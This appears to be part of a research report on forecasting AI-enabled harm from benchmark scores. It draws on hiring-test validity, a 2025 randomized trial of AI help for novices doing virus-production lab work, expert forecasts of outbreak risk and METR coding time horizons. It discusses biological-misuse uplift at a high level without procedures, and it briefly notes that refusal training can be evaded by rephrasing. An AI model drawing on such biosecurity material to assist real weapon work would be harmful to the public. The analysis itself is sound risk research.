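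Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) lowered most of these figures in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They also reported how much validity varies between settings, which the 1998 summary had left out.

| Hiring method | Validity, Schmidt and Hunter | Validity, Sackett and colleagues | Standard deviation across settings | Value that about 90% of settings exceed |
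|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

An employer who picks the higher-scoring of two applicants on an ability test will get the better worker about 67% of the time if the test's validity is 0.51 and about 60% of the time if it is 0.31, compared with 50% when choosing at random. These figures assume that scores and performance follow bell curves.

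The four best methods in the revised ranking are all specific to the job: structured interviews, job knowledge tests, work samples and one kind of questionnaire about the applicant's background. This is a reason to prefer AI tests that closely resemble the dangerous task over general exams. But work samples, which resemble the job about as closely as a short test can, still have a validity of only 0.33.

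Several tests that make different mistakes can predict much better than any one of them. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found an average validity of 0.47 across all combinations of five common hiring methods, compared with 0.51 using the older figures.

### The dispute over range restriction

Most of the drop for ability tests comes from a statistical correction. Employers can observe job performance only for the people they hired. If they hired people with high scores, the study covers a narrower range of scores than the full applicant pool, and the correlation comes out too low. Psychologists call this range restriction and correct for it by scaling the correlation up.

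The size of the correction depends on how the employer chose whom to hire. An employer who hires the top half of applicants on the test alone cuts the spread of scores to 60% of what it was, and the standard correction raises the correlation by about two-thirds. If the employer hires the top half on another measure that correlates 0.5 with the test, the spread stays at 92% and little correction is needed. About 80% of validity studies are of this second kind, because researchers tested existing employees. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviews had taken large corrections from the few studies of applicants and applied them to all the rest.

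In one review of European studies, the raw correlation between ability and performance was 0.29. Allowing for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.40, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.62. Yet only 20 of the 120 studies had supplied an estimate of range restriction, and 78% had tested current employees. Sackett and colleagues kept the 0.40 figure. The estimate for work samples fell because of a newer review of the evidence, not because of the range restriction correction.

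*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the case for leaving out the correction for range restriction. Critics rightly point out that a lack of data on range restriction does not show that none occurred. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* adds that many employees may have been hired partly on similar ability tests, and that the revised figure ignores differences between simple and complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues replied that they favour correction wherever researchers have the information to do it properly. They also calculated that the highest plausible correction would raise the validity of ability tests only to 0.36.

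*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found a still lower correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. The dispute has continued, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for continued use of the tests.

A test's measured validity can depend more on the choice of outcome than on the choice of correction. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a US Army study in which general mental ability, after correction for range restriction, correlated 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. Some hiring tests may therefore appear weak because the ratings they are checked against are poor. Counts of AI-assisted attacks have a similar weakness, because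 reporting is patchy and investigators cannot always tell whether the attacker used AI.

### What carries over to AI tests

Medicine and hiring both needed many pairs of scores and outcomes to check their short tests. Early hiring studies typically had 40 to 70 employees each, and their results disagreed so much that psychologists believed for decades that a test's validity depended on subtle differences between workplaces. In the late 1970s, Schmidt and Hunter showed that much of the disagreement was chance variation in small samples. AI researchers with only a few models to compare could easily make the same mistake of treating chance variation as real differences.

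A test's validity also depends on how it is used. A marker may meet Prentice's criteria for one treatment but not for another. In the 1998 figures, ability tests had a validity of 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones. Similarly, a hacking benchmark that predicts how much a model helps professional security testers may be a poor predictor of how much it helps beginners. A developer who wants to use the benchmark to predict both needs outcome data on both groups.

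Range restriction is likely to affect AI data too. If developers hold back the models with the most alarming scores, or release them only with strong safeguards, nobody will observe what those models would have done in ordinary use. The correlation between scores and harm among the remaining models will look too weak. A forecaster who takes that weak correlation as proof that scores don't matter would shrink their forecasts too much. But a correction made without good data can easily overshoot, as the hiring dispute shows.

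The arrhythmia drugs suggest a further risk when developers act directly on the score. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse exam questions about viruses. The model's score would fall, but a user who rephrased the questions might get as much help as before. The old relationship between scores and uplift came from models without that training, so it would no longer apply.

Medicine and hiring both deal with fairly stable subjects. Human hearts work much as they did in 1989, and many jobs change little over a decade, so a relationship measured in one set of studies has a good chance of holding in the next. AI models often change before researchers have finished studying them. Attackers also learn which uses of a model work, share them and switch methods when defenders respond. The correlations from hiring therefore probably overstate how well an AI test of similar quality would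 predict harm. They are less useful for judging whether a forecast is too high or too low, since attackers who learn to use a model well can do more damage than its early scores suggested.

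## The 2025 laboratory trial: virology scores and novices at the bench

Biology offers an unusually good chance to follow one generation of AI models from test scores to practical work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each expert answered questions from their own specialty, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For each question, test-takers had to select all the true statements from a list.

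A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that any novice with access to o3 could now consult something like a virologist. But that access might not help the novice do anything in a laboratory. Two groups of researchers then studied novices, one as they answered biology questions on a computer and the other as they did laboratory work. Both groups gave some participants AI models from mid-2025 and compared their results with those of participants who had only the internet.

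### Novices at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten novices, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer coding and planning tasks, usually one per person, either with or without models.

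Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this odds ratio as being 4.16 times more accurate, but after statistical adjustment, accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models. Experts without AI scored 22%, so a model could beat most experts without getting most questions right. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had expert scores. But the comparison favours the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half for each question and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

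The models usually did better alone than with a novice. On a test of molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 28% on it, and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam in full online, which may explain part of the novices' lead.

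The models gave novices no measurable advantage on the longest task, a 13-hour exercise in planning how to engineer a virus. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models didn't help because every participant had been given the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. Only about 15 people attempted the exercise, so the result is weak evidence. It still matters for forecasting because the exercise's subject was the closest of the eight tasks to that of the laboratory trial.

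### Eight weeks at the bench

Hands-on studies of novices had been very small. One pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had ten participants, all employees who had never done this kind of laboratory work. In a ten-person study with two equal groups, one person's success changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger randomized controlled trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet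 only. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI models.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3. The models ran without the companies' usual safety filters, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

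Hong and colleagues call three of the five tasks the core sequence because together they represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic code. In these tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce a harmless virus. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring tiny amounts of liquid with a pipette and measuring a quantity of RNA.

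Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who graded their work did not. Two couriers who did no grading collected the samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together. Hong and colleagues also registered their main measure of success, completing all three core tasks, before the trial began. This made it much harder for their expectations to influence the result.

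| Task | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

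The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main measure, and every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Many experts had predicted a larger benefit.

The strongest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and participants' progress may have affected how often they attended.

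The AI group also got further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the work after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the last step of molecular cloning. Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

### Why the main result is imprecise

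Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. With so few successes, luck can change which group appears to do better. One more success with models and one fewer without would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.23, and the headline would have been that AI helped.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, far more than did. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and somewhat better evidence against a tripling.

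The difference in completion rates between the groups with and without AI was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. It is therefore unlikely that mid-2025 models would have helped more than about 7 extra novices in every 100 finish under these conditions. An increase of 7 could still be large in relative terms, because so few people finished without AI.

The trial also shows that multiplying success rates across the stages of a job can underestimate how many novices could complete all of it. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. If success at cloning and at virus production had otherwise been unrelated, about two people in each group would have completed the core sequence. Instead, four did in one group and five in the other, because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another.

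### What the 1.4× estimate measures

To get a steadier estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They did this after the trial, so the result carries less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. This model allows for differences in participants' ability and assumes that AI has a broadly similar effect on every task. It therefore pulls each task's estimate towards the average of the others, a form of shrinkage.

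Their paper gives three similar-looking intervals that measure different things. The first, 0.24 to 2.62, is for the raw ratio of 0.79 for completing the core sequence. The second, 0.69 to 2.35, is for the statistical model's estimate of the same ratio, which is 1.32. Active Site rounds this second interval when it says that uplift for the average novice lies between 0.69× and 2.4×.

The widely quoted figure of about 1.4× is the statistical model's prediction for a typical task of the same general kind that was not part of the trial. The unrounded figure is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps on such a task. The interval for the raw ratio has the same upper limit, 2.62, by coincidence.

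The 1.42× figure is not the uplift for making a virus, and neither is the result of cubing it to cover three tasks. Cubing gives 2.9×, more than twice the statistical model's estimate for the core sequence. Gains do not simply multiply when the same able people tend to succeed at several tasks, and in this trial the AI models helped little with one of the three.

### An illustrative shrinkage factor

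The two studies provide one pair of values for estimating the shrinkage factor b. The computer tasks suggested an uplift of 4.16×, and the estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42×. If the base rate is 1×, meaning that a model makes no difference, the formula for ratios becomes 1.42 = 4.16^b. Taking logs of both sides gives:

b = ln 1.42 / ln 4.16 = 0.35 / 1.43 ≈ 0.25

A forecaster who started from the fourfold gain on the computer tasks should have kept about a quarter of it on the log scale. The earlier hypothetical example of shrinkage also had a b of 0.25, but this is a coincidence.

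The estimate of b is very uncertain. Replacing 1.42 with the two ends of its interval gives values from about −0.2 to 0.7. A value of −0.2 would mean that better scores on computer tasks go with slightly worse laboratory work, while at 0.7 a forecaster should keep most of what the scores suggest. This range does not include the uncertainty in the 4.16×, which alone would move b between 0.18 and 0.36.

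The calculation also mixes two kinds of ratio, since 4.16 compares odds and 1.42 compares success rates. The difference matters most for easy tasks. In cell culture, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio of success rates could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone using AI had succeeded. But the choice of ratio makes little difference to b, which is about 0.29 using success rates for both studies and about 0.23 using odds for both, with the five laboratory tasks averaged on the log scale. The choice of task matters more, because b is about 0.4 for cell culture alone and about −0.1 for cloning alone.

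A single pair of values cannot establish b, even if both are exact, because many lines pass through one point. The calculation picks one line by assuming that no uplift on the computer means no uplift in the laboratory. The same pair would also fit a constant bias that makes every computer-based result 2.9 times too high. For a new model with a 10× uplift on computer tasks, shrinking with a b of 0.25 predicts about 1.8× in the laboratory, while dividing by 2.9 predicts about 3.4×.

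The two studies also had different participants, tasks and definitions of success. A forecaster who relied only on the 13-hour virus-planning exercise would have predicted no uplift, and the laboratory results would have looked slightly better than expected. Because novices took part in both studies, this b does not measure the difference between a model working alone and a person using it. Models alone usually outperform novices who use them, so a forecast based on a model's own score would probably have needed more shrinkage.

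The laboratory result is itself a stand-in for the ability to cause harm. The work was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and the virus was easier to make than influenza. But participants also had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks outside the laboratory and could not ask anyone for help, which made the work harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most capable models could do.

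### Hands-on skill, poor use of the models or bad advice

Some commentators took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn more by doing and watching than by reading. Others thought the models were not good enough yet. If the main obstacle is manual skill, a better chatbot may help little and b could stay low for years, but if the models gave bad advice, a b measured in 2025 could soon be out of date.

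The participants' accounts give some support to the first explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone may be a better way than reading to learn techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them increasingly thought models would have helped.

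The individual task results fit this explanation less well. Cell culture relies heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most clearly on this task. Molecular cloning begins with choices that people can make entirely on a computer, where a chatbot ought to be most useful, but the AI group did no better than the internet group on that task.

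*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is weak protection against misuse, because the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic laboratory skills. The three work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial's cell culture results support their argument. But fewer than one in five participants completed cloning, and about the same proportion completed virus production, so most novices could not complete even fairly basic work within eight weeks.

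Participants may also have used the models badly. Some hardly used them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells or equipment can show a problem that a novice cannot describe. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better, which suggests that some others rejected good answers.

Hong and colleagues found that heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. They take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the data are too imprecise to settle the matter. The estimated odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The amount of use is also a poor measure of how well people used the models, because people who are stuck may ask more questions.

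The case for bad advice as an explanation became stronger in November 2026, when *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a reanalysis of the cloning task. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a US research institute, read participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the participants' laboratory notebooks. Cloning was a good task for testing this explanation because a person who starts with the wrong pieces of DNA will fail however good their technique is.

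Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 reached the bench with a plan that could work, according to the notebooks. In their last attempt, 27 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces and another four chose an unsuitable method. In the original analysis, most of the failures had seemed to happen at the bench, because 56 people requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task. However, many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

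Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 21% of all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit, because some of those with a bad plan might have failed at the bench anyway. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful. Even so, the reanalysis shows that much of what had looked like a lack of manual skill was a failure to choose correctly on a computer.

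These figures cover only the group with models, but uplift depends on both groups. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people completed the task without AI advice. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the task. That is 1.75 times the internet group's rate. Bad advice could therefore explain why the models did not help with cloning, but even on these generous assumptions, correcting it would not have produced a fourfold gain.

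Bad advice and poor use of the models also overlap. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models do, and made several serious mistakes that the newer models don't. The researchers conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. Their finding concerns the quality of the advice, so a forecaster still has to estimate how much of that improvement a novice could turn into successful laboratory work.

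Active Site has committed to repeating the trial as models improve. Repeating it with 2026 models, alongside new computer-based tests, would provide a second pair of uplift measurements to compare. If uplift in the laboratory rose in proportion to uplift on the computer, that would point to a constant bias in the 2025 comparison. If laboratory uplift rose much more slowly, the case for heavy shrinkage would be stronger.

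## What forecasters expected of the laboratory trial

In August 2025, the month the trial ended, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks panels of experts and skilled forecasters to predict developments in AI and other fields. Before the results were available, the institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the outcome.

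The main question was what percentage of novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. The ratios and gains below are calculated from the group medians.

| | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 15 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |

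The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The trial team's planning assumption also implied roughly a doubling.

### Overrating novices and overrating the models

The median forecast for the AI group was 5.2 times too high. Forecasters overrated novices in general, since their forecast for the internet group was 1.8 times too high. They also overrated the models' help, expecting an uplift of 2.25× when the trial measured 0.79×, an overestimate by a factor of 2.85. These two errors multiply to give the full error of 5.2, and on a log scale the second accounts for nearly two-thirds of it.

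However, the measured uplift is based on only nine successes. If the trial's statistical estimate of 1.32× is closer to the truth, forecasters overrated the models' help by a factor of only 1.7, about as much as they overrated novices. Their 12% forecast for the internet group may have been right, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%. The four successes among 77 people in the AI group are compatible with about 2% to 13%, so both the overall forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' 16% were clearly too high.

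The virologists' forecast for the internet group was more than four times too high, but their forecasts implied an uplift of 1.3×, which almost matches the trial's statistical estimate. Experts may therefore judge fairly well how much a model helps even when they misjudge how hard a task is for beginners. But the virologists may also have forecast a small uplift because they expected so many novices to succeed without a model that they saw little room for improvement.

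Hong and colleagues report that far more of the internet group succeeded at cell culture than the trial team had expected, while cloning and virus production proved much harder. A forecaster who assumed that beginners are bad at laboratory work would have been wrong about cell culture.

The forecasters had already partly discounted the test scores. Despite o3's high score on the virology test, the median forecaster expected AI to multiply novices' success rate by only 2.25×. The computer tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied suggested an uplift of 4.16×. On a log scale, the forecast is a little over half of that uplift, and the trial's estimate of 1.32× is about a fifth. Applying the earlier shrinkage factor of a quarter to the forecast would discount the same scores twice.

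### Superforecasters and subject experts

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but the evidence that they were better than the experts is weak. Parry and colleagues compared superforecasters with all the experts combined, and virologists with everyone else, on the forecasts for both groups of novices. None of the four differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group (p = 0.065). In more than 75% of random resamples, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest.

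That check accounts for chance in which forecasters were chosen, but not in how the trial turned out. There was only one trial, and because every group's forecasts were too high, the group with the lowest forecasts was bound to look most accurate. If 20% of the internet group and 30% of the AI group had succeeded, the virologists would have been closer than the superforecasters. A ranking based on 12 questions put ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts in the top 15, but the questions were all about the same trial, so they are not 12 independent tests.

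A much larger set of forecasts supports some of the same conclusions. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects, and expertise in the field did not make them more accurate. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

But DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that the average forecast, though too high on average, predicted the actual effect quite well. A single trial cannot show whether forecasts of AI trials follow the same pattern. If they do, it is better to subtract the usual overestimate and then shrink the forecast only a little, since heavy shrinkage would discard much of what the forecasters got right.

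### How the result changed estimates of outbreak risk

The institute also asked for the probability of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, meaning one that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. Both laboratory accidents and deliberate releases count. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately gave an only slightly lower median of 0.18%.

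Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters had made much larger cuts to their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus.

There are good reasons for the smaller change in outbreak risk. The trial tested whether novices could do laboratory work, which covers much of the first three steps between a score and harm, but it provided no evidence on the last step, from having the ability to causing harm. An outbreak could also come from a state programme or an accident among professionals, and the models of 2028 will be far more capable than those in the trial. METR adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. People who had expected little uplift also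 had less reason to change their forecasts after seeing the result.

The change cannot all be attributed to the trial, because forecasters had also seen each other's predictions before they answered again, and their risk estimates moved closer together. Even the 15 most accurate forecasters, whom the result should have surprised least, lowered their median from 0.18% to 0.10%, a proportionally larger cut than the whole panel's.

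### From laboratory uplift to outbreak risk

The survey also provides a rare estimate of how laboratory uplift affects the risk of harm. Forecasters estimated the risk of an outbreak under several possible results of a repeat trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded. It rose to 0.7% if 25% succeeded while the internet group stayed at 5%, a fivefold uplift, and to 1.3% if 50% of the AI group succeeded.

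These answers can be put into the share-of-risk formula, 1 + s(u − 1), to find s, the share of the risk that runs through the route the model makes easier. Setting the uplift u to 5 and the change in risk to 0.7 / 0.3 gives:

s = (0.7 / 0.3 − 1) / (5 − 1) ≈ 0.33

The forecasters answered as if about a third of the risk came from novices who could do this kind of work. Because the medians are rounded, the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. With a share of one-third, a tenfold uplift should raise the risk to 1.2%, close to the 1.3% they forecast.

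Given this share, applying the 4.16× from the computer tasks without shrinkage would roughly double the outbreak risk, from 0.3% to about 0.6%. Applying the 1.42× estimated for a typical laboratory task would raise it only to about 0.34%.

It also allows a rough check on whether forecasters changed their minds enough. If they had expected an uplift of 2.25× and then concluded that there was none, then with a share of one-third their estimate should have fallen from 0.3% to about 0.21%, almost exactly the 0.2% they gave. But they had also overestimated novices. If the risk depends on how many people succeed with AI, and forecasters now expected about 9% to do so by 2028 instead of 27%, their estimate should have roughly halved, to about 0.15%. That would make the update somewhat too small, but medians rounded to 0.3% and 0.2% are too coarse to show whether it was.

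The figure of one-third has other possible explanations. For example, forecasters may have taken a fivefold uplift as a sign that the models had improved in many ways, and so could also help experts or help plan an attack. Some risk models encourage this kind of inference. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts consider what broader abilities a model probably has if it can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. If forecasters reasoned this way, less than a third of the risk they predicted depends on novices' laboratory skills.

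Other explanations would imply a higher share. Forecasters may have assumed that such an alarming result would lead governments and companies to tighten safeguards, which would limit the rise in risk. They may also have suspected that a fivefold result was partly luck. If they believed the true uplift was only threefold, the same answers would imply a share of two-thirds. People who answer a series of "what if" questions with rising success rates may also feel obliged to give a higher risk each time.

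Most forecasters thought that success in the trial's tasks would correlate strongly with the ability to make an influenza virus. They saw a weaker link between the trial and an actual outbreak, so their doubts were mainly about whether that ability would lead to harm.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the same link by breaking it into parts: how many people could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. The estimate covers only individuals and very small groups. In the main scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of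 0.1% and 0.6%.

In this model, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises 11-fold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people do not have doctorates in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that people without these doctorates are less likely to attempt an attack than people with them. Righetti also assumes that graduates without them become twice as likely to try once AI makes the work easier, an effect that the simple share-of-risk formula leaves out.

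Righetti's estimated sevenfold rise is steeper than the survey's roughly fourfold rise for a tenfold uplift, partly because Righetti excludes accidents and state programmes, which novice uplift would barely affect. The two estimates are not independent because Righetti was a senior author of the trial and the institute helped run the review. Both depend largely on judgement, and Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%.

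### Forecasts for 2026 and 2030

After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their predictions for future trials but still expected progress. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

The narrow range for 2026 shows only how closely forecasters agreed. It doesn't show how precisely anyone could predict the result, because if the true success rate were 7%, a group of 77 people could easily produce a result of 4% or 10% by chance.

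The forecasts also came before Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed the cloning task and found that 2026 models gave better advice. Under the generous assumptions used earlier, good advice would have about doubled the AI group's success at cloning. If completion of all three core tasks had doubled too, it would have reached about 11%, a level forecasters did not expect until 2030. After overestimating the 2025 result, the forecasters may have overcorrected when they predicted the next one.

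### The institute's earlier study of biological risk

An earlier panel made the opposite mistake about test scores. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. The median expert estimated the 2028 risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

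Most participants thought that AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had reached it by April 2025, only months after the survey. AI had probably also passed another of the panel's milestones, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. Most of these forecasters predicted the test score at least five years too late, while the later panel overestimated what such scores would mean in the laboratory.

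The experts may also have given the test too much weight. Their median forecast of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and 1.5% if AI scored highly on a written test. These medians are too close to show a real difference. But making the virus is much closer to causing harm than answering questions about it, so rating the two conditions about equally dangerous leaves little discount for the gap between the test and the laboratory. Alternatively, the experts may have expected a model with a high test score to help trained biologists too.

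The later panel's median forecast was 0.3%, even though o3 had already met the condition that the earlier experts expected to raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Different people answered the two surveys, and the later one defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. Expectations about safeguards may also have lowered the later forecast, since the earlier experts thought that measures against misuse of AI models, together with compulsory screening of DNA orders, would cut the risk in the influenza scenario from 1.25% to 0.4%. Even so, a forecaster who had accepted the 1.5% in early 2025 would have ended the year with an estimate five times as high as the later panel's.

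## Coding agents: test scores, accepted work and developers' speed

Coding offers more opportunities than biology to compare test scores with outcomes, because developers use AI models every day and their work leaves a record. Forecasters also rely heavily on coding scores. Much of AI research consists of writing and running code, so a model that codes well might speed up the development of its successors. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers METR's best-known coding measure the best benchmark for predicting when very capable AI will arrive.

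Code that passes a test may not be good enough to use. Even usable code may not save a developer time, because someone has to check it. Faster coding may also do little to speed up research if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works or how much of a person's day it could replace.

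METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks, mostly in software, typically eight times each, and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. The version that METR (2026) describes can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that no single kind of problem dominates the fit.

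With an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of success is 50% on a 12-hour task and about 30% on a 48-hour task. It reaches 80% only for tasks of about 1.2 hours, so someone who needs reliable work should expect much less than the 12-hour figure suggests.

The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the Opus 4.6 estimate, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

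| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

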